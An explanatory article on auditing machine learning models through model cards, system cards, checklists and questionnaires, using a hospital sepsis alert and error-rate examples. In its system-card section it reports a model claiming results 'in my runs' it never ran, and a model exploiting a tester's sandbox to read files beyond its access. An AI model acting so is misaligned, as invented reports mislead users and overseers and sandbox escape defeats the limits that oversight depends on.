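# Auditing machine learning models with model cards, checklists and questionnaires

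## What a documentation-based audit is

A documentation-based audit examines a machine learning model mainly through what its developer has written about it, with few or no new tests of the model itself. The written evidence is often a model card (a short structured document with the model's intended uses, test results and limits), a checklist that the development team works through, or a questionnaire that the developer must answer. Developers use these documents to examine their own work, and buyers and regulators use them because they often have no other way to examine the model.

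In a typical case, a hospital is considering a sepsis alert from the company that supplies its electronic health records. The alert is a program that reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and warns the staff when a life-threatening reaction to infection looks likely. The hospital committee that must approve the alert has not seen the patient records used to train it and had no part in the company's tests, so it has to rely on the company's description.

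Many hospitals buy models in this way. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that about two thirds used predictive AI. Of those, 74 percent had models from their records vendor, 68 percent had models from other companies, and 55 percent had developed some of their own. A hospital can test a purchased model on its own patients. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7 percent of hospitals with such models in 2024 checked the accuracy of all or most of them, and 56.9 percent checked for bias. Where nobody ran a check, most of the evidence about a model probably came from its vendor.

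Since January 2025, a US federal rule has specified much of what that account must contain. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and its rule HTI-1 requires vendors who supply predictive tools with certified software to give users 31 "source attributes". The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists among them the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. ONC calls the set an AI model card, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) likened it to a nutrition label. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, aims to reduce the burden on software developers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*,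 reported that it removes the model card requirement completely. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, after which hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it.

### Models, evaluations and audits

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, which are called the training data. For the sepsis alert, these would be the records of past patients, marked to show who developed sepsis. An evaluation is a test of the model, usually on data that the developer kept out of training. The result depends heavily on the choice of data. *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*, guidance from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, gives the example of a model that is 94 percent accurate on its training data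 and 87 percent accurate in testing. A committee that saw only the higher figure would expect too much of the model. Even the lower figure applies only to the developer's test data, which may be very different from the data on the hospital's own patients.

An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. These criteria can come from a law, an industry standard, or principles the company has set for itself. An audit is broader than an evaluation, which may supply only part of the evidence. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes much the same distinction, treating the evaluation as the assessment that someone runs on the model during the audit.

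The auditor's position largely determines what the auditor can see. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a procedure for audits by a company's own employees, who can inspect training data and unfinished versions of a model before launch. Outside auditors are freer from the company's internal pressures, but Raji and colleagues noted that they can often only send inputs to the finished model and study its outputs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes external audits with more access, in which standards bodies, audit firms or researchers also examine datasets, system logs and technical documentation, and may have legal power to interview staff. A customer such as the hospital is also independent of the vendor, but its access is limited by its contract and the vendor's goodwill.

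Some researchers would not call much of this auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, requires a true audit to have an independent auditor and follow a recognised standard. Most of the audits it reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and over 66 percent were concepts or proposals. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for those that also cover the development process. The stricter usage is reasonable, because a company that reviews its own paperwork and announces that it has passed an audit invites unearned trust. But insiders, customers and outside examiners all work from the same kinds of documents, and the broader usage lets us compare what each can learn from them.

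### What reading can and cannot establish

In a documentation-based audit of the sepsis alert, the committee would compare the vendor's document with its own requirements. It might ask whether the training data came from patients like its own, whether the vendor reported results for the very old, and whether the intended use covers an intensive care unit. By reading carefully, the committee can find gaps, contradictions and poor matches, but it cannot tell whether a plausible accuracy figure is wrong.

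In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this limit central to their case for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where auditors depend more on what the company supplies to a top level where they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible at present. An audit based only on documents would rank near the bottom of this scale.

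Documents are nonetheless the best evidence on some matters. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, point out that nobody can work out from a finished system how its developer governed the work. An examiner with access to the sepsis alert could measure its accuracy without any documentation, but no amount of testing would show who labelled the training records, what reviews the team held before release or why it accepted a known weakness. If the team did not write these things down at the time, they may be very hard to reconstruct. The value of a documentation-based audit therefore depends on the claim being checked. A document about performance stands in for a test that someone could run, but documents may be the only evidence of how the developer acted.

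A document of this kind also doesn't make the model intelligible. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works, and explainability is the degree to which a person can understand how it reached a particular result, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. A nurse could learn from the vendor's document how the company built and tested the sepsis alert (a process-based explanation), but not why the alert sounded for a particular patient (an outcome-based explanation).

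### Documents, transparency and readers

Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency. A company may keep a complete file on a system and never release it, or release a version that omits some details. The hospital's committee sees only what is released. If a model card has little detail, the committee cannot easily tell whether the vendor did little testing or tested thoroughly and did not publish the results.

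More disclosure does not always help. Partnership on AI warns that a company could hide key information under a lot of less important material. It also recommends fitting a document to its audience. A non-technical page may suit a consumer, but policymakers and advocacy groups could not use it to audit a model in a high-stakes setting.

Winecoff and Bogen call the people who write documents producers and the people who read them consumers. One person can be both, as when a compliance officer reads an engineering team's account of a model and writes back with limits on its use. The distinction helps explain the dispute over the hospital rule. ONC justified the removal partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the change, accepts this but argues, as did some public commenters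 on the rule, that clinicians were never the main consumers. On this view, the cards served the governance, procurement and safety staff who decide whether a tool goes live, and who could later compare its behaviour with the vendor's description. Low readership among clinicians is a good reason not to display the cards at the bedside, but weak evidence that the hospital has no use for them.

### Where the documents came from

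Model documentation draws on practices from older industries. Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets that describe how a component performs under different test conditions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the model card, cites those datasheets as a precedent and takes the idea of listing unsuitable uses partly from warning labels on food and toys. It also notes a similarity between model cards and TRIPOD, a medical guideline on what researchers should report when they publish a model for diagnosis or prognosis.

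Two further precedents concern differences between groups that averages can hide. Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues likewise wanted models to have separate test results for different groups or conditions, alongside any overall score, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had recently found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documents that came with such systems gave buyers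 very little warning of these failures.

Several groups of researchers proposed remedies in 2018 and 2019. Data Statements and Datasheets for Datasets both describe where the data came from, what they contain and what they are fit for. FactSheets cover a whole AI service. Model cards cover the trained model, and Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to attach a dataset document to each card. More proposals followed, and by 2024 Winecoff and Bogen had analysed 37 documentation frameworks.

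### The three instruments

A model card is for people who did not build the model. The developer fills it in, ideally in one or two pages, and releases it with the model. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that software engineers would use cards to choose between models, organisations would use them to decide whether to adopt one, and people harmed by a model could use them to seek a remedy. The developer decides how much to disclose, since the proposal expressly does not require companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. AI companies also publish system cards, which are longer reports on a model or product as released and usually cover safety tests and safeguards.

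A checklist is mainly for the development team, who use it to confirm that they have taken or considered each step while they can still change the outcome. Raji and colleagues trace the practice to aerospace, where designers use checklists to keep important questions and possible failures in view, and they caution that a team may tick the boxes without thinking. Researchers have also written checklists for examining a model's fairness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) applies one to models that predict whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. For an auditor, a completed item is evidence that somebody claims to have considered a problem, but without supporting notes it gives little idea of what they found.

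In a questionnaire, a buyer, regulator or internal reviewer sets the questions, the developer answers them, and the asker keeps the answers and sometimes scores them. The questions may be the same as a model card's headings. Partnership on AI's sample questions, such as how a model's output is meant to be used and what data the developer trained the model on, come from both FactSheets and model cards. But the asker chooses the subjects, so the developer can't skip an awkward one unnoticed. Hospitals may soon turn a federal label into a questionnaire of their own. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the label's 31 source attributes into their purchase agreements and to require the information again with every update.

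### Kinds of evidence

Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documents improve how organisations govern AI. Only eight of the 37 frameworks came with empirical evidence about their use. More often, the people who proposed a framework, or another group, had just filled in its template for a real or imaginary model. This shows that the form can be completed, but not that a busy team will complete it or that a hospital committee will make better choices after reading it.

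Other evidence comes closer to answering those questions. There are theoretical reasons to expect an effect, because a developer who must report results by age group may run tests that they would otherwise have skipped. Content analysis, in which researchers code published documents for their contents, can establish how often developers leave out test results or limits, but usually not whether the statements they do make are true. Experiments can isolate the effect of a document by giving it to only some participants, but they lack the deadlines and commercial pressures of real work. Interviews can cover those pressures, but they rely on people who may prefer to present their own practice well. Checking whether a document is accurate requires comparing it with the system it describes. Evidence from legal requirements helps answer the more practical question of what companies disclose when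 disclosure is mandatory, and how much that depends on enforcement.

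## What a model card reports and how it is filled in

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card with nine sections and filled in two cards as examples. One describes a smile detector, a program that determines whether the person in a photograph is smiling. It has a single task with two possible answers, which makes it a convenient example of what goes into each section.

### The nine sections

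A card opens with a Model Details section, which lists who developed the model, when they developed it, what type it is and which version the card describes. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built version 1 of the smile detector in 2018, using a convolutional neural network, a common design for models that process images. An auditor needs the version number because a fault in one version may be absent from the next. The developer's name can help readers spot a conflict of interest.

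Under Intended Use, the developer describes the intended tasks and users and warns against unsuitable uses. The smile detector is for adding cartoon smiles to photographs, finding smiling pictures and describing images to blind people. Mitchell and colleagues advise against using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs recorded only whether a face appeared to smile.

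The Factors section covers conditions that could change the model's performance, including the group a person belongs to, the instrument that recorded the input (such as a camera) and the environment (such as poor light). The developer makes two lists. Relevant factors are all the conditions that could foreseeably matter, and evaluation factors are those for which the card reports results. If the lists differ, the developer should explain why. For the smile detector, the relevant factors were gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The evaluation factors were only gender and age, because those were the labels available in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. An auditor can compare the lists to see which risks the developer identified but did not test. The comparison won't reveal risks the developer never thought of, since those are missing from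 both lists.

The Metrics section covers which measures were chosen, why, and how uncertain the results are. The Evaluation Data and Training Data sections identify the datasets. Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing on public datasets, so that outsiders can repeat the work, and including difficult cases. For a model meant for one workplace, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with people the model might handle less well, such as children and the elderly. They accept that training data may be confidential, but want the developer to report at least each group's share of the data. For the smile detector, they used one part of CelebA for training and another for testing. The test photographs were new to the model but still showed celebrities, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary family snapshots.

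The Quantitative Analyses section contains the results, broken down by the evaluation factors. Unitary results cover one factor at a time, such as all men or all older people, and intersectional results cover combinations, such as older men. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were White women and the factory workers were Black men, so the figures for women and for Black people could both look acceptable while the company hired no Black women.

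In Ethical Considerations, the developer discusses sensitive data, possible harms and who they might affect. If the developer cannot estimate a risk, it should record that it considered the risk but could not determine its size. Caveats and Recommendations covers remaining issues, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests needed in light of the results.

### Four ways to count errors

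The smile detector gives each photograph a score and reports a smile if the score passes a threshold, in this case 0.5. A true positive (TP) is a smile that the model detects, and a false positive (FP) is a smile that it reports on an unsmiling face. A true negative (TN) is an unsmiling face that it classifies correctly, and a false negative (FN) is a smile that it misses. The card uses four error rates based on these counts:

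- **False positive rate**, FP / (FP + TN): the share of unsmiling faces that the model calls smiling.
- **False negative rate**, FN / (FN + TP): the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- **False discovery rate**, FP / (FP + TP): the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong.
- **False omission rate**, FN / (FN + TN): the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong.

The false positive and false negative rates are fractions of the faces that are actually unsmiling and smiling, respectively. The false discovery and false omission rates are fractions of the faces that the model labels as smiling and unsmiling, respectively. These rates are easy to confuse, and the smile card itself wrongly describes the false discovery rate as a fraction of the negative predictions instead of the positive ones.

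Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 200 photographs of older men and 200 of younger women and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| | Older men | Younger women | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| False positives | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| False negatives | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| True negatives | 120 | 64 | 184 |
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
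| False negative rate | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| False discovery rate | 20.0% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| False omission rate | 4.0% | 13.5% | 7.5% |

If the card gave only the false negative rate, the detector would appear to treat the two groups identically. It would even meet equality of opportunity, a common definition of fairness that requires equal false negative rates. But when the detector reports a smile on an older man, it is wrong one time in five, compared with one time in 21 for a younger woman. The pooled rate of 10.4 percent does not show this difference, because it is about half the rate for older men and twice the rate for younger women. The false omission rate, by contrast, is much higher for younger women, so a "not smiling" result is much less reliable for them. A developer who was free to pick one measure could therefore use accurate numbers to present the detector as fair, as worse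 for older men or as worse for younger women.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. Different people may care about different errors. The operator of a surveillance system wants it to miss few people, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. Raising the decision threshold usually reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so a digital card would ideally have a slider that lets readers see the results at other thresholds.

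The false discovery rate needs particular care because it depends on how common smiles are. In the invented test, 65 of the older men were smiling, compared with 130 of the younger women, so the detector had more chances to make a false positive among the older men and fewer real smiles to find. If 65 percent of the older men had been smiling, as among the younger women, and the detector had kept the same false positive and false negative rates, their false discovery rate would have been about 6 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from the mix of photographs, and only a little from differences in the detector's error rates. The same effect could mislead a hospital that buys a sepsis alert. If sepsis is rarer among its patients than in the vendor's test data, a larger share of its alerts will be false, even if the model's false positive and false negative rates are the same in both places.

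The 20 percent is also uncertain, since it rests on only 75 "smiling" verdicts. Its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 75), or about 4.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 29 percent. The same calculation for younger women gives about 1 to 8 percent, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But intersectional groups can quickly become too small to give precise rates. If 15 of the 75 verdicts concerned older men with dark skin, and three of those were wrong, the rate would still be 20 percent but the interval would run from about zero to 40 percent. For the real smile card, Mitchell and colleagues calculated intervals by bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test results to see how much each rate varies.

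### The two example cards

Mitchell and colleagues found that the real smile detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups. It also had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, so it missed more of their smiles. They concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse group of people, and suggested training it further on pictures of older men. They thought it would be most useful where finding a smile matters more than confirming its absence, as in an app that picks out fun moments from a photo collection.

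The card has no results for skin type, but it acknowledges the uneven errors that Buolamwini and others had reported. A reader therefore learns that the risk exists and that nobody measured it for this model, which is enough to justify asking for another test before using the detector on a varied population.

The second example describes a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Its developer, Jigsaw, defined a toxic comment as a rude or disrespectful one likely to make people leave a discussion. The card recommends the classifier for helping human moderators and advises against letting it moderate on its own. The tests used artificial sentences made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. Results for harmless and abusive sentences about gay people, for example, could then be compared with results for similar sentences about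 other groups. Real comments are less suitable because some groups attract far more abuse, so their names appear disproportionately in toxic text.

The metric was pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on any threshold. Pinned AUC measures this for comments about one group mixed with comments about other groups. Version 1 of the classifier performed poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5 performed much more evenly, after the Perspective team had worked to reduce the bias. A card written for version 1 would have been very inaccurate for version 5, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release. They also suggest that routine cards might help teams find such faults earlier. This is plausible, but the example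 cannot confirm it because some users had already noticed the problem in version 1. The card also includes the caveat that the artificial sentences cover a narrow range of comments.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They thought a card should accompany a model only after a careful review has found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweigh its risks. They wanted cards to be used alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (in which people try to make the model fail) and better ways for users to report problems.

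### How general-purpose models changed the form

A large language model can respond to almost any written request. One person may use it to translate a contract, another to write software and a third to discuss an illness. No developer could list every use, let alone test each one for every group of users. The model can also cause harms that a smile detector cannot, such as helping someone make a weapon. When it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with little supervision, it may take actions that nobody authorised.

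System cards for these models concentrate on dangers and capabilities. They also cover safeguards, such as separate programs that block certain requests, which affect what a user can get from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training and about 50 on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also covers data and training, then internal deployment, and then assesses the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI itself. The company also issues shorter summaries, such as the *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, which compares the model's safety with that of an earlier model and refers readers to the full card. A summary like this may be enough for a casual user, but an auditor needs to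 know how the company ran each test.

### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is 212 pages long. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, while Mythos has looser restrictions in some fields and is available only to vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a newer version on 9 November. The form of the card seems to have changed little, since the section numbers cited in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer card, largely match those in the September card for 5.1.

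The table sets the September card against the nine sections of the original proposal.

| Section proposed for model cards | Counterpart in the Claude 5.1 card |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, the two configurations and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026; the introduction gives no size or architecture |
| Intended Use | General access for Fable and vetted access for Mythos; a separate Usage Policy covers prohibited uses |
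| Factors | No section of its own; tests vary the language, standing instructions, safeguards and version of the model |
| Metrics | Explained test by test, including rates of harmless responses and refusals |
| Evaluation Data | Explained test by test; a mixture of public benchmarks and private tests |
| Training Data | A paragraph on sources and filtering; a later review of misbehaviour during training |
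| Quantitative Analyses | Most of the document, from weapons and cybersecurity to coding and health |
| Ethical Considerations | Spread across several sections, including child safety, mental health and the welfare of the model itself |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Spread throughout, alongside the results concerned |

The section on training data falls short of the original proposal. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It explains how its web crawler works but does not give the proportions of these sources, so a hospital could not learn from the section how much medical text the model was trained on, or in which languages.

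Breaking down results by group is harder for a general-purpose model, and here too the card is often less detailed than its predecessor. Anthropic tested for demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which asks about attributes such as age, race, gender and disability. One question mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. Without further information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Mythos 5.1 answered all of these ambiguous questions correctly, and 89.9 percent of those that included the necessary information. Its bias scores were 0.03 percent and −0.91 percent, where zero means that its errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. The card reports only totals across all attributes, so readers cannot see whether the errors cluster around, say, disability. A total close to zero could also hide a bias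 towards stereotypes about one group and away from them about another.

A similar problem affects the results for languages. Anthropic acknowledges in the introduction that "Output quality varies by language". The section on multilingual performance reports an average accuracy of 94.0 percent on a test in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo. The average would be the same if 41 languages scored 95 percent and one scored 53 percent. Nothing suggests that the real scores were so uneven, but a Yoruba speaker cannot rule out a low score for Yoruba from the average alone.

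The card is more informative about the conditions in which people use the model. Here it disaggregates results by environment instead of by user. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged Fable 5.1's responses appropriate 94 percent of the time on the company's own chat service, give or take 7 points. Through the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, the figure was 60 percent, give or take 14. The API test had no system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. A company planning a counselling app therefore cannot rely on the chat service's results, and Anthropic advises such developers to add safeguards comparable to the chat service's.

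Many of the safety results are error rates under other names. In a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of malicious requests and helped with 98.4 percent of sensitive but permitted ones. If we count a refusal as a positive, and every failure to help as a refusal, the false negative rate is 9.7 percent and the false positive rate is 1.6 percent. The test contained 61 requests of each kind, so about 2 percent of the refusals were mistaken. Among real users, the share of malicious requests is probably far smaller. If it were 1 percent of the two kinds combined (an invented figure), about 64 percent of refusals would be mistaken at the same error rates. A customer cannot work out from the card's figures alone how often a refusal will be justified, because that depends on what the customer's own users ask.

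Some of the evidence has no counterpart in the two example cards. Mitchell and colleagues listed interpretability methods as an optional addition, and Anthropic reports results from one called a natural language autoencoder. This tool describes in words the numbers active inside the model at a particular point in a text. A Claude-based investigator applied it to conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, and looked for places where the description differed from what the model had written or done. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

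In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second of its two strategies won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run the game. At that point in the text, the tool described the model as never having run the test and inventing an account of doing so. This is closer to an outcome-based explanation than anything in an ordinary model card, because it concerns why the model produced a particular statement. But it is limited evidence about the released model, since all the internal data came from an early version, most of the conversations had already been flagged as concerning, and a model generated the descriptions. The findings therefore can't show how often the released model invents results, and a reader puzzled by a different answer can't get an explanation of it from the card.

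Anthropic also includes findings that reflect badly on the model. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and reported that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. These disclosures make the card more credible than a purely favourable one, but they do not establish that it is complete. Checking that requires comparing documents with systems.

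Companies also revise system cards after publication, so an auditor should keep a copy of the version used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a change log that records small corrections, including a benchmark score lowered from 70.7 to 70.6 percent and a "model card" changed to "system card". Other revisions affect how to interpret the results. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, explaining that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

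Third-party checks, originally proposed to accompany model cards, now sometimes appear inside them. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Claude 5.1 itself, but outside organisations ran some. For the later Mythos 5.2 card, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, summarised its own assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on strong performance on one such task and on information that Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview. The summary is more independent than Anthropic's own results, but it depends partly on what the company chose to disclose. For a broader view of how far Anthropic has automated its research,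 METR refers readers to a separate assessment for which it had much more internal information.

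## How checklists, questionnaires and internal audits work

Checklists and questionnaires come in three main designs. With a checklist, the team only confirms that it has taken each step. In an open questionnaire, the team answers in its own words, which should make it think and give readers something to examine. In a scored questionnaire, each answer earns points, and the total determines what the team must do next.

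Suppose the vendor of the sepsis alert has to show that it considered very old patients. On a checklist, it ticks an item. In a scored questionnaire, it selects "yes" and the total changes by a point or two. In an open questionnaire, it describes the tests it ran and the number of patients over 85 in them, and the hospital committee can ask why there were so few. In an internal audit, employees from outside the product team collect these documents and then test the system themselves.

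### A fairness checklist designed with its users

Other industries have had trouble with checklists. After a series of airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots had skipped or merged items that seemed redundant. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own routines. Many surgeons at first refused to use checklists. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues feared that AI ethics checklists would have the same problems, since few of their designers had involved the intended users. Most of the AI checklists also consisted of yes-or-no questions, which made hard decisions look like simple compliance.

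They therefore designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Most were product managers, data scientists, engineers or designers. The researchers first held 14 interviews about how teams handled fairness problems and what they wanted from a checklist. They showed the interviewees a surgical checklist but no fairness checklist, to avoid influencing their answers. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues wrote a first version based on existing lists and earlier research.

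Thirty-eight people then took part in two rounds of workshops. They attached notes to items they wanted to change, add or remove, and put coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. After the first round, the researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of how introducing it at a company might go well or badly. Participants in the second round commented on both and drew storyboards of their own.

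The items follow six stages of a system's life: envisioning, defining, prototyping, building, launching and evolving it. In the first stage, the team examines its plans for possible harms to different groups, such as stereotyping or worse quality of service, and weighs these harms against the expected benefits. When it defines the system, it asks affected groups, subject experts and colleagues to comment on the datasets and the proposed definition of fairness. After launch, it monitors whether the system still meets its fairness criteria. The researchers also looked for "pause points", moments when development already stops and a team could work through the items without an extra meeting.

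For the sepsis alert, the team might ask at the first stage whether late warnings would be more common for some patients than others. The checklist sets no maximum difference. Teams choose their own criteria, because Madaio and colleagues wanted the items to start discussions. They followed the example of structural engineering, where checklists ensure that the right people have met and talked about risks that nobody could list in advance.

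Practitioners mainly wanted the checklist to give fairness work official status. At most of their companies, this work depended on individuals who happened to care and who risked being seen as obstacles. One participant said that, when time is short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Another wanted a "big red button" that would let anyone halt a launch without becoming known as a troublemaker. As a precedent, one participant recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but that such problems now blocked a release.

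Participants mainly feared that a checklist would make it seem that a team could guarantee fairness by following a procedure. One had seen people complete security checklists and then wrongly assume that their software was secure. Others expected teams to game any numerical target. But participants also wanted to tie fairness to the performance measures that managers already watch. One suggested a quarterly report to a vice-president that rated each product manager green, yellow or red. Such a report would give managers a reason to provide time for the work, but also give teams a reason to make their work look better than it was. Madaio and colleagues left numerical thresholds out of the checklist, but a company that rated its managers on completed items could create the same problem.

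Participants found items on consulting affected groups and monitoring fairness after launch especially difficult. They lacked the resources and methods for consultation, and their teams monitored speed, revenue or user numbers but typically had no process for monitoring fairness. An auditor with little time should probably start by asking for evidence on these items, since they are the most likely to be ticked without the work having been done.

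The study is good evidence of what practitioners thought of the design. But the researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people interested in fairness, and no team had yet tried the checklist on a real product. Participants also expected that each team would have to adapt it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later took up this problem in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, noting that general-purpose resources can be too vague to use. Regulators face it too. The European Union's data protection supervisor, in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions (EDPS, 2026), recommends fitting oversight to the context and the level of risk, with more formal procedures where the risk is high.

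### FactSheets: a supplier's answers to its customers

Raji and colleagues recommend replacing yes-or-no items with requests to describe how the team assessed a risk. An open questionnaire consists largely of such requests. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed one in *FactSheets* (2018) for companies that sell AI services. A service may combine several models, such as separate ones to recognise speech, translate it and speak the result. The combination might fail even if each model works well alone, so the researchers wanted a document about the whole service.

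Arnold and colleagues based FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and gives its evidence. In many industries these declarations are voluntary and rest on the manufacturer's own tests. This may not be enough for products with higher stakes. In the United States, for example, an approved laboratory has to test children's products. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, and expected customers to favour suppliers who completed them. They thought independent certification might follow for the riskiest services.

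The questions cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage, which is the record of the data and model versions behind it. One question is "Are the service outputs explainable and/or interpretable?" The supplier should also say how it produces explanations, who they are for and whether anyone has tested them with people. The vendor of the sepsis alert might reply that the screen shows nurses which vital signs raised the score most, but that the vendor has never checked whether nurses understand the display. The hospital would then know to test this before relying on the explanations.

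A supplier can also answer very briefly. Arnold and colleagues completed a sample FactSheet for an imaginary fingerprint verification service, and the whole answer on explainability is "No." "Proprietary" is a valid answer too, and the imaginary company gives it when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance. Arnold and colleagues still expect a supplier that keeps its algorithm secret to name the general type and provide sample outputs with explanations.

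A buyer can find problems in the same sample by comparing its answers. The company acknowledges that its service works less well for people with a history of manual labour, whose hands often have cuts. Under fairness, it reports no systematic differences between groups, but it tested only its own employees and other office workers in the building. That test was unlikely to detect the problem the company already knew about. The company also names six performance measures but gives results for only five. It omits the share of genuine users rejected when the system accepts no more than one impostor in a thousand, which is very important for a door lock. The omission may be a slip in an invented example, but a buyer could spot it without access to the service.

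Arnold and colleagues proposed two safeguards against selective reporting. Industry standards, rather than the supplier, would set the measures and test conditions. Suppliers could add results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and would issue a new version for every change to the service. An auditor could then see a poor early result as well as the better ones that followed.

### The European Union's assessment list

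FactSheets are for customers, but an organisation can also answer questions purely for its own benefit. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent advisory body set up by the European Commission, wrote *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) for this purpose. The list has sections on human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, the effects on society and the environment, and accountability. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of an earlier version, according to the Commission's web page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The Commission calls the list a checklist there, but the expert group wanted it to encourage "thoughtful reflection" and recommends completing it with lawyers, buyers and front-line staff as well as engineers.

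The part on explainability has only two questions. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions. The traceability questions include whether the organisation can work out which data and which model or rules led to a particular decision. The expert group accepts that people cannot always explain why a model produced a given output. When they can't, it suggests relying on traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. These measures mostly explain the process rather than the outcome.

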